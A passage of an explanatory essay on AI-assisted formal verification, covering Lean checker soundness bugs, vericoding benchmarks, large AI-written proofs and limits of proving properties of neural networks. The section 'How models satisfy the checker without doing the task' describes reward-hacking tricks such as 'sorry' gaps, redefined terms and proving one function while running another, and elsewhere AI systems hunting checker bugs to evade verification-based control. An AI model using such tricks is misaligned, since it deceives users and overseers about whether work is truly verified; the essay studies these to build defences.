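A contributor to the Linux kernel mailing list recommended Necula and Lee's method for packet filters in 1998, but programs for Linux's eBPF system carry no proof. eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter, lets users load small programs into the kernel for tasks such as monitoring and network security. Before loading a program, the kernel's own verifier follows the paths the program might take, tracks the range of values each register could hold, and rejects the program if it can't confirm that every memory access is in bounds.

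This is convenient for the sender, who needs no theorem prover. But the kernel must now contain software that works out why a program is safe, which is far more complicated than a proof checker, and mistakes in it are security holes. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used an error in the verifier's range tracking to gain full control of a Linux machine. The verifier also has to work quickly, so it uses approximations and rejects some safe programs, which programmers then rewrite until they pass.

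In 2025 Hao Sun and Zhendong Su, of ETH Zurich, published an extension to the verifier that brings back proofs. When the verifier is about to reject a program because it can't establish some fact, such as that an index is always below 64, it sends the problem to a solver outside the kernel. If the solver returns a proof, a small checker inside the kernel confirms it and the verifier continues. The solver can be arbitrarily large and complex because the kernel doesn't have to trust it. The old verifier remains in the trusted base, though, so this is only a partial return to proof-carrying code, and it doesn't address bugs that make the verifier accept unsafe programs.

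### What the 2023 paper adds

Tegmark and Omohundro keep Necula and Lee's exchange but apply it far more widely. Necula and Lee dealt with memory safety in their experiments, although they noted that a policy could also require a program to release a lock before finishing. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs of any property that people can state formally, and they expect AI systems to find proofs too complex for people to create. If they are right, finding invariants will no longer limit the method, but people will still have to write the specification.

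Long proofs also take longer to check. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the operating system keep a record of which proofs it has checked, so that each program needs checking only once. The record must identify the exact program, specification and checker version. If the checker turns out to have a bug, the system must check every proof again before relying on the record.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) extends the idea from programs to single actions, such as an AI agent's approval of an invoice. The method turns a rule into a polynomial that equals zero when the rule holds and is positive otherwise. An equation *a* = *b* becomes (*a* − *b*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. For example, the rule "the amount *a* equals the order *b*, and the approver *p* is employee 1 or employee 2" becomes (*a* − *b*)² + (*p* − 1)²(*p*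 − 2)². The agent then attaches a short cryptographic proof that the polynomial equals zero, and this proof can keep the figures secret. The receiver has to trust the cryptography as well as the rule, and Gabbay notes that the proof doesn't show that the rule was the right one.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Everything described so far depends on the checker, and checkers had serious problems in 2026. Most AI-written proofs use Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. Lean's proof checker is called the kernel, but it is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

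On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's proof checker accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the error to a bug in Lean's checker, and the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

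Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users can define new types of data, and a definition may use another type with a parameter that never appears in its contents. Lean's checker replaced that other type with a simplified copy that lacked the parameter, so it never examined what the user had put there. A user could hide a malformed expression in the parameter's place and prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

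Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the software that prepares definitions for the checker would have caught the malformed expression. An attacker had to send the definition to the checker directly. Some people suggested blocking that route. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand or tamper with the computer's memory, so the checker itself has to reject bad input, wherever it comes from.

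Lean (2026) reports in the release notes for the fix that the exploit worked even through comparator, the tool the developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest. Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, the developers had fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. De Moura said of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening," according to the computer-security site Openwall (2026).

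VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rates the flaw 6.8, or medium severity. That seems fair for mathematics, where a false proof can stand for three days without hurting anyone. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, such a bug in the checker would let any program run on the protected GPUs until somebody noticed and updated every GPU. The attacker would be an AI system with a strong reason to look for such bugs.

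### How much a second checker helps

The usual defence is to run the proof through several checkers written by different programmers. The checker nanoda accepted the Collatz disproof because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed about a week before the bug in Lean was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. De Moura takes the episode as evidence that second checkers work, since it took two separate bugs and an out-of-date copy of nanoda for both checkers to accept the false proof.

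Lawrence Paulson, the original author of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is more skeptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that the main checker had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it breaks down too. He would prefer to put much less into the kernel.

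Two days later there were such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's checker, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one it found. But the notes to a later Lean release describe another soundness bug whose false proof nanoda also accepted. Second checkers are worth having, but their mistakes are not independent, because their programmers follow the same design and find the same parts difficult. Multiplying two small failure rates would also be a mistake, because an attacker can search for a false proof that both checkers accept.

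A stronger defence is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude models wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of a contradiction. Con-leche needs fewer instructions than Lean's official checker and checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

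The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. It was also checked by the official Lean checker, so there is some circularity in relying on it. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still make the program behave incorrectly, as in Thompson's example of the doctored compiler. To reduce that risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking method. To compromise both versions this way, two unrelated compilers would need matching bugs.

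Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. So far, then, the danger comes from people who use AI to look for bugs, but Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has to work against AI systems that look for them unprompted.

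The size of proofs is becoming a problem too. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines, and one recent project has over 50 million. De Moura says the current method of running external checkers does not scale to projects this large. Metamath's 300-line checker is much easier to trust than any of Lean's, but somebody would have to translate all these proofs for it.

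### Tests for an AI-written proof

A sound checker is still only part of what a reader needs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard runs the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one by an AI system:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
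2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the standard axioms?
4. Does a second checker agree?

A person who can read Lean has to check that the formal statement matches the claim. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Compiling can also take a lot of memory. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

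The question about axioms is needed because a sender can assume the conclusion as an axiom. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files that all compile, though five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposes two of the tricks. Another trick skips the checker, and only running the finished proof through a checker reveals it. Three more files change the meaning of the symbols, and every checker accepts them because the proofs are valid, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice.

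Software around the checker can mislead people too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying its usual blue tick marks next to a nonsensical proof short enough for the margin of a page. The bug was in how Lean cuts up strings of text, not in the checker's logic.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports how a website applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an extra axiom because a library they depended on had changed. Thirteen statements on the pages describing the results claimed more than the files proved.

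## AI systems that write the code and the proof

Until recently people had to write proofs about programs themselves. The best-known example of the effort this takes is the operating-system kernel seL4. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work, finished in 2009, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), so each line of code took about 23 lines of proof. At the same effort per line of code, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would take about 90,000 person-years.

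The 2009 seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code follows an abstract description of the kernel, whatever requests programs send it. This rules out crashes and stray memory accesses inside the kernel. But the proof assumes that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware all work correctly. Later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors, and showed that a correctly configured kernel keeps programs from reading each other's data. These later proofs leave out timing, so they don't cover leaks through a shared cache.

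### Splitting a proof into lemmas

The halfway statements that Tegmark and Omohundro recommend save even more work if the searcher splits the halves too. For a 100-bit proof, one split leaves about 2 × 10^15 candidates to try. Splitting the proof into quarters leaves about 130 million in total, and splitting it into ten 10-bit pieces leaves only about 10,000, which a laptop could try in an instant.

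These figures assume that somebody has already supplied the right intermediate statements, or lemmas. A false lemma has no proof, and proving a true but irrelevant one wastes effort. Good guesses are therefore very valuable, while bad ones only waste time, because the checker rejects any proof that relies on an unproved lemma.

The largest public example of such splitting comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how a team of Claude agents produced the 13-million-line Lean proof in 11 days through 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of about 440 lines each. The agents shared a graph of sub-theorems with a plain-language description of each one, so that they could find and reuse each other's work. They generated about six billion tokens (word fragments). However, Anthropic notes that the graph closely follows Andrew Wiles's original proof,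 so the most important splits came from a human mathematician. A new program has no existing proof to follow, so the AI has to find the lemmas itself.

### The vericoding loop

The most detailed public description of vericoding comes from the Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT, with Tegmark as a co-author. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used ordinary language models without any special training, in a simple loop:

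1. The model receives a formal specification with gaps where the code and the proof should go.
2. It writes text to fill the gaps.
3. A script searches this text for known ways of cheating and inserts it into the task file.
4. The language's proof checker runs on the whole file.
5. If the script or the checker objects, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It gets five attempts at most tasks, and ten at an especially hard group about very large numbers.

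One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification defines which lists of digits are valid and what number each list stands for. The ones digit comes first, so 011 stands for 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The program must return a valid list that stands for the sum of its two inputs.

Suppose the model writes a program that adds digit by digit, as children learn to do, but leaves out the last carry. For 6 + 5 the program returns 110 (in binary, lowest digit first), which is 3 instead of 11. The checker reports that it can't establish the required sum, and the model adds the missing digit. The program is now correct, but the checker still can't confirm this without a loop invariant. A suitable invariant is that after *i* digits, the result so far plus the carry times 2^*i* equals the sum of the numbers represented by the first *i* digits of each input. After three digits of 6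 + 5, this gives 3 + 1 × 2³ = 11. The model adds the invariant, and the checker can now confirm the program for inputs of every length.

In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver completes much of the remaining proof once the model has supplied the invariants and a few hints. In Lean, the model has to choose the proof steps. The models in the benchmark wrote programs easily in all three languages and failed mainly on the proofs.

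### What the September 2025 scores measure

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 compiled and passed quality checks. Its advertised success rates are the share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved: 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
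| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Combining the models' results is legitimate, since a user could run all nine and use the checker to pick out the successes, but it makes comparisons over time misleading. According to the abstract, AI "improved progress" from 68% to 96% in about a year on DafnyBench, an older set of 782 Dafny programs that lack only the hints for their proofs. The 68% is the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, while the 96% combines several. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, which is still a large improvement because failures fell from 32% to 11%.

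The Lean figure also leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8%. Most tasks in the benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, and success fell as solutions got longer. Describing the task in English as well as in logic made no significant difference on the one group of problems where Bursuc and colleagues tried it.

### From single functions to whole repositories

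Lean was the weakest language in 2025, but scores on Lean problems have risen quickly. CLEVER is a set of 161 Lean problems in which the model must write the specification, the program and the proof. Its creators found that every method they tried struggled, according to the newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Even when Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications, the nine models they tested solved only 8.1% of the problems between them. By May 2026, Sosso, Arora and Spitters had found in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026) that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems.

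Agents have also reached or approached the maximum score on part of VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 missing proofs from 23 real Lean projects. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) used a subset of 100 tasks. The benchmark's creators had reported 65 successes on these tasks with Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Code with the model Opus 5 solved all 100 for $135, but some of its proofs relied on project lemmas that have unfinished proofs or use methods outside Lean's standard axioms. Under a stricter rule that allows only the standard axioms, it scored 89. Lwin's own framework, which adds search tools and a separate reviewer, raised that score to 96 and lowered the cost to $111. Lwin didn't test the other 400 tasks, which may be harder.

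In VeriSoftBench, the program already exists and the agent writes only a proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., August 2026) is closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, because the agent writes both the code and the proofs. *Vero* turns 43 real software projects, 30 of them in Python, into Lean projects with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. One specification requires a newly opened bank account to have a balance of zero. An agent solves a project only if it proves every specification. The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent, even when it received working code and only had to write the proofs.

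The freedom to write their own code sometimes helped the agents, as when they replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. On the harder projects it hurt them, because rewriting one function broke proofs elsewhere. The failures were concentrated in properties that involve many parts of a program. The agents worked on each specification separately instead of first building the shared library of lemmas they needed. Splitting up the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required the same skill, but Wiles had already done much of that work.

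Agents directed by people have gone further. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how they verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching, in the proof assistant Rocq. The work took 102 days from the initial idea. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, about three-quarters of seL4's size, and the proof has 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel. A human team would have found a proof this long unbearable to write, and nobody had to read it because Rocq checked it.

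The xv6 proof covers the actual bytes of the compiled kernel, so the trusted base includes Rocq and the model of the RISC-V computer but not the compiler. The model lets the processor reorder memory reads but allows little other reordering of memory operations. The RISC-V standard allows more, so the theorem might not hold on a chip that reorders operations in ways the model excludes.

### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

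Most software already exists, and not all of it will be rewritten in Lean. An October 2026 study by researchers from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem therefore started from compiled programs, as Necula and Lee had done with their packet filters. Theorem had earlier used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean. This took about two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

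The specifications came from tests that programmers had already written. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by *fuzzing* them, or feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test is a short program that passes its input to some part of the library. Even after years of running, a fuzz test shows only that the library didn't crash on the inputs it was given. Claude had to prove that the library wouldn't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

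EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as the program exiting normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer put in the code). In Anthropic's study, Claude proved this property for 239 fuzz tests. Proving this property avoids much of the trouble of writing specifications, because "does not crash" means the same for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet reader.

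*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total size in its title. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. By comparison, Necula and Lee's largest filter had 47 instructions. To check the result without relying on Anthropic's word, a receiver has to run Rocq on all 600,000 lines.

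Looking for proofs also turned up bugs. If some input crashes a program, every attempt to prove that the program never crashes will get stuck, often near the bug, until the bug is fixed. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

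The study went beyond crashes in two cases. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal version of Python's rules. Python has no official formal rules, so the researchers checked this version by comparing the interpreter with the ordinary one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95%, and the remaining disagreements were known edge cases. The proof covers every program, but the evidence that the formal rules match Python's comes from testing.

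The guarantees have gaps that an attacker could use. They don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries linked at run time, or faulty hardware. They apply only to the ways of calling a library that the fuzz tests use, and a library can return wrong answers without crashing. They also concern programs compiled for RISC-V, while most servers and phones use x86 or Arm processors, which run different machine code.

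*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security companies Zellic and V12 believe is the first published proof about everything a Linux process does while running an ordinary x86 program. The companies combined AI models with expert guidance. Leip writes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

### Signal

The Beneficial AI Foundation has chosen the encrypted messaging app Signal for Signal Shot, its own attempt to verify a large, widely used system. In August 2026, *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) cited Signal Shot as an example of current efforts to verify a major application end to end, so the project was still unfinished.

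Signal's core cryptographic library is written in Rust, so a Lean proof about it needs a Lean version of the code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a way to do this for production cryptographic code. One tool translates the Rust into Lean, existing Lean libraries supply the mathematical definition of what the code should compute, and two commercial AI provers write the proof. Because the proof is about the Lean version but users run the compiled Rust, the trusted base includes both the translator and the Rust compiler.

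A proof that the cryptographic code computes the right function would be useful, but it would fall far short of proving that nobody else can read a user's messages. That also depends on unproved assumptions about the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, and on the security of the phone, since spyware can read messages from the screen without breaking any encryption.

### How models satisfy the checker without doing the task

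Models are rewarded for any file the checker accepts, so they sometimes find ways to get a file accepted without proving what the user wanted. A few of these tricks work even when the checker has no bugs.

| Shortcut | Why the checker accepts it | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap marked "sorry" in Lean, or assume something false in Dafny or Verus | The checker takes the gap for granted, and anything follows from a false assumption | A setting that forbids such gaps, or a list of the axioms used |
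| Replace the required result with "true" | The new statement is trivial | Inserting only the model's code and proof into a clean copy of the task |
| Redefine a word in the statement | The statement looks unchanged and is now easy to prove | Rejecting definitions that change what existing names mean |
| Tell Lean to run a different function from the one in the proof | The proof is valid for a function that never runs | Banning the commands that allow this |
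| Exploit a weak specification | The proof is valid | Hidden tests and human readers |

Lwin gives an example of how a model could prove a false claim by redefining a word. In Lean's mathematical library, the greatest element of a set must belong to the set and be at least as large as everything else in it. A model could redefine "greatest" to require only that the number belong to the set. It could then prove that 5 is the greatest element of the set containing 5 and 9, without changing the theorem's wording. Lwin's framework rejects such definitions. It also starts a new reviewer for each finished proof. The reviewer can't see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the proof, so that reasoning can't sway its review.

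Bursuc and colleagues worried that a model could open a comment in one gap and close it in another, so that the checker would ignore any part of the specification in between. They never saw a model do this, but they did see models try several simpler tricks, and they added checks for those. Checking for known tricks works for a benchmark, but it is a poor defence against the attackers that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, who will look for new ones.

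In Necula and Lee's design, the receiver computes the statement to be proved and never relies on the sender's version. Vero, by Ye and colleagues, works similarly. It copies only the agent's permitted text into a fresh project, then rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a short approved list. It also uses a rule-based detector and a language model to look for subtler tricks, such as proving one function but running another, so even this careful design relies partly on an AI's judgement.

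Checking the proof doesn't help if the specification is too weak. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language. Models gave trivial solutions where the specification allowed them, and the researchers reasonably counted this as correct behaviour. Some tasks also require the program to pass ordinary tests afterwards. The model never sees these tests, because it could easily write a program that passes every test it was shown. A specification that no program could meet would cause the opposite problem by making a good agent look bad. Vero lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible, and this exposed several mistakes that its human reviewers had missed.

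### How the 2023 prediction has turned out

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to automate the writing of verified programs soon, and it largely has for small programs with a clear specification. Proofs that once took experts weeks now cost a dollar or two. In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream. Eleven months later, Keles wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that it was hard to deny this had happened.

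Much of the new work is less rigorous than the word "verified" suggests. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a Claude model describe one of Anthropic's developer tools in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this as a way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't prove the code correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. Keles is also wary of systems described as formally verified, since they can still have bugs. For example, *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime.

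In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents prove parts of a common decompression library memory-safe over 1,595 sessions. Humans still had the final say over models and specifications, the role that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to reserve for them. The proofs cover only the C source code, so they would not have revealed the back door that an attacker hid in the same library in 2024 by tampering with its build scripts and test files. Verifying the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did, is safer where possible.

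The prediction looks premature for large systems. The 2023 plan needs AI to produce proofs for entire operating systems and data centre software, quickly enough that industry could require such proofs. On Vero, agents working alone still fail on more than a third of projects that are far smaller than these systems. The closest example to a whole operating system is xv6, which is about one six-thousandth the size of Linux, and the work on it took more than three months.

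## Turning trained neural networks into provable code

AI systems can now write small verified programs for tasks that people know how to specify. But neural networks also learn tasks that nobody can program by hand, such as translating between languages. Tegmark and Omohundro's most disputed claim is that most of the powerful systems people eventually deploy still will not be neural networks.

### Why networks might be needed only for learning

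A neural network is a long calculation controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, so training can use calculus to find which way to adjust every weight at once to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. This method doesn't work for writing a Python program, because changing one character often breaks the program, so a search has to try an enormous number of separate candidates.

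Tegmark and Omohundro credit the success of neural networks to their differentiability and argue that their inscrutability contributes nothing. They expect that once a network has been trained, verified software can do its job just as well.

A trained neural network is already ordinary code, consisting of a fairly short program that mostly multiplies and adds, and a huge table of weights. Rewriting the program in another language doesn't make the network easier to prove things about, because the table is the part nobody understands. The claim that networks can be turned into code is therefore interesting only if the table contains an algorithm simple enough to prove things about. Tegmark and Omohundro note that older methods beat networks at filling in values between data points in a few dimensions, but this is little evidence about tasks like translation or conversation.

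They suggest two ways to extract the algorithm. One is to have the model write down the algorithm it has learned, as a physicist can write down how objects fall. They worry that this may take human-level intelligence, so the method might come only after the systems it was meant to make safe. The other is to give a second AI the first one's weights and have it work out the algorithm. This would automate *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their answers. Mechanistic interpretability has a big advantage over the study of brains because researchers can read every weight and the activity of every neuron in a network.

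### Programs extracted from small networks

Tegmark's group at MIT soon tried the second route. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a few internal numbers at each step. They then used an automatic method called MIPS to try to turn each network into a Python program.

The network for adding binary numbers has two internal numbers, so each of its states is a point on a plane. Ten thousand of these points fell into four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. With four states and four possible pairs of incoming digits, a table of 16 rows describes everything the network does, and MIPS looked for short formulas that reproduce the table. The formulas showed that the network had learned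 ordinary addition with a carry. One bit is the output digit, which is 1 if the two digits and the carry include an odd number of ones. The other is the new carry, which is 1 if they include at least two ones.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30, and missed 13 of those that MIPS solved. This comparison is outdated, because language models have become much better at programming. MIPS's 30 failures are more informative, because the researchers had already discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. In some cases, the clusters were blurred and the table contained a few wrong entries. In others, such as finding the most common digit, the network stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS could not handle.

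Some of the extracted programs were correct but odd. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number, and outputs the difference between 884 and what remains. Michaud and colleagues also translated the binary adder into Dafny by hand and proved it correct. But their proof covers only ten-digit binary numbers, and there are about a million pairs of those, so a computer could have tested them all.

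Language models use a different design, the transformer, in which each position in a text draws on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes how programs were extracted from small transformers. The method first translates the network into a program, written in a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, then deletes everything that makes little difference to the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character, translation produced a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which count the characters and pick the most common.

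The method worked best on networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 items and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Some networks handled the longer inputs on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method extracted programs for all eight. Networks also handled the longer inputs for 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as balanced brackets), and the method succeeded for nine of them. It failed on the networks that couldn't handle the longer inputs. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, although parts of one might.

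The full translation matches the network exactly, given a simplifying assumption about one component, but nobody could read it. The short program only has to agree with the network on at least 90% of test inputs. Disagreement on the rest matters less for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because they need a proof that the extracted program meets its specification, whatever the network would have done. If an extraction error makes the program violate the specification, no such proof will exist. Agreement with the network matters when people want to keep using the network, or when the only available specification is "do what the network does".

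### Proving how accurate a network is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the network and tried to prove things about it directly. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, but each extra number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64.

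To find shorter proofs, the researchers looked at how the networks work. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy what they attend to. Given 10, 12, 15 and 14, a typical network puts about three-quarters of its attention on the 15. Because of the networks' structure, one that is right about 10, 10, 15, 14 and about 12, 12, 15, 14, along with a few similar lists, must also be right about 10, 12, 15, 14. So it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers.

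| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Rely on the fuller explanation of the network | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in every row. A shorter proof covers less of the network and relies on worst-case assumptions about the rest.

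A network with a proved accuracy of 95.3% can still be wrong on about 790,000 lists, and an attacker can choose one of them. An ordinary program that compares the four numbers is right on every list, which can be proved in a few lines. For this task, Tegmark and Omohundro are right that it is better to deploy code.

### Why bounds on large networks become useless

Gross and colleagues found that small errors in their explanation of a network compounded into huge worst-case errors. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* − *x* shows how this can happen. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. Subtracting the range [*c*, *d*] from [*a*, *b*] gives [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*], which runs from the smallest possible difference to the largest. If *x* lies in [0, 1], then *x* − *x* gets the range [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. The calculation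 doesn't account for both ranges describing the same *x*, so it allows one to be 0 while the other is 1.

Splitting the range into [0, ½] and [½, 1] and treating each half separately narrows the answer to [−½, ½], and a thousand pieces narrow it to [−0.001, 0.001]. But halving the range of each of *d* inputs produces 2^*d* pieces. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, represents each word or word fragment with 768 numbers, so halving the range of each number would produce about 10²³¹ pieces.

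Depth makes this worse. Suppose one layer computes *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y*, and the next computes (*u* + *v*)/2 and (*u* − *v*)/2, which equal *x* and *y*. If *x* and *y* lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 for *u* and *v* and the same range for the final outputs, which is twice as wide as it should be. After ten such pairs of layers the range is 1,024 times too wide, and after twenty, about a million times.

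The network's width adds to the problem. If 768 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 28, but a worst-case bound has to allow for 768.

Better methods track how quantities depend on each other. In a 2024 online discussion, Omohundro argued that advanced AI provers could use such methods to find the true bounds. A critic replied that tracking every dependence takes exponential time. The critic added that large AI systems don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, so a strict proof would also have to cover the worst possible rounding.

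Until 2026, people had to write a compact proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate one from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes activity in many layers using a shared set of features. The proof calculates an upper limit on the error after each layer by multiplying the previous error by the most that the layer can magnify a difference, then adding any new error. The resulting bound is meaningful for single layers of one type but useless for the whole model, even though the model has only 33 million weights and writes simple children's stories.

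Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simplified stand-ins that researchers often interpret in place of a network's own layers. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the apparent topic from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much the stand-ins for GPT-2's layers can differ from the real layers under such rewording. Training one stand-in with the verifier in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably survived. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, since a single synonym changes its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Each proof covers only one layer and too small a range of inputs to be combined with the others into a proof about the whole model.

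Gross and colleagues suggested estimating a network's typical behaviour instead of its worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, does this for large untrained networks with less computation than running them on random inputs. Such estimates could be very useful for predicting average performance, but they don't replace a proof against an attacker, who will look for the rare inputs on which the errors are all in the same direction.

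### Whether smarter networks can explain more

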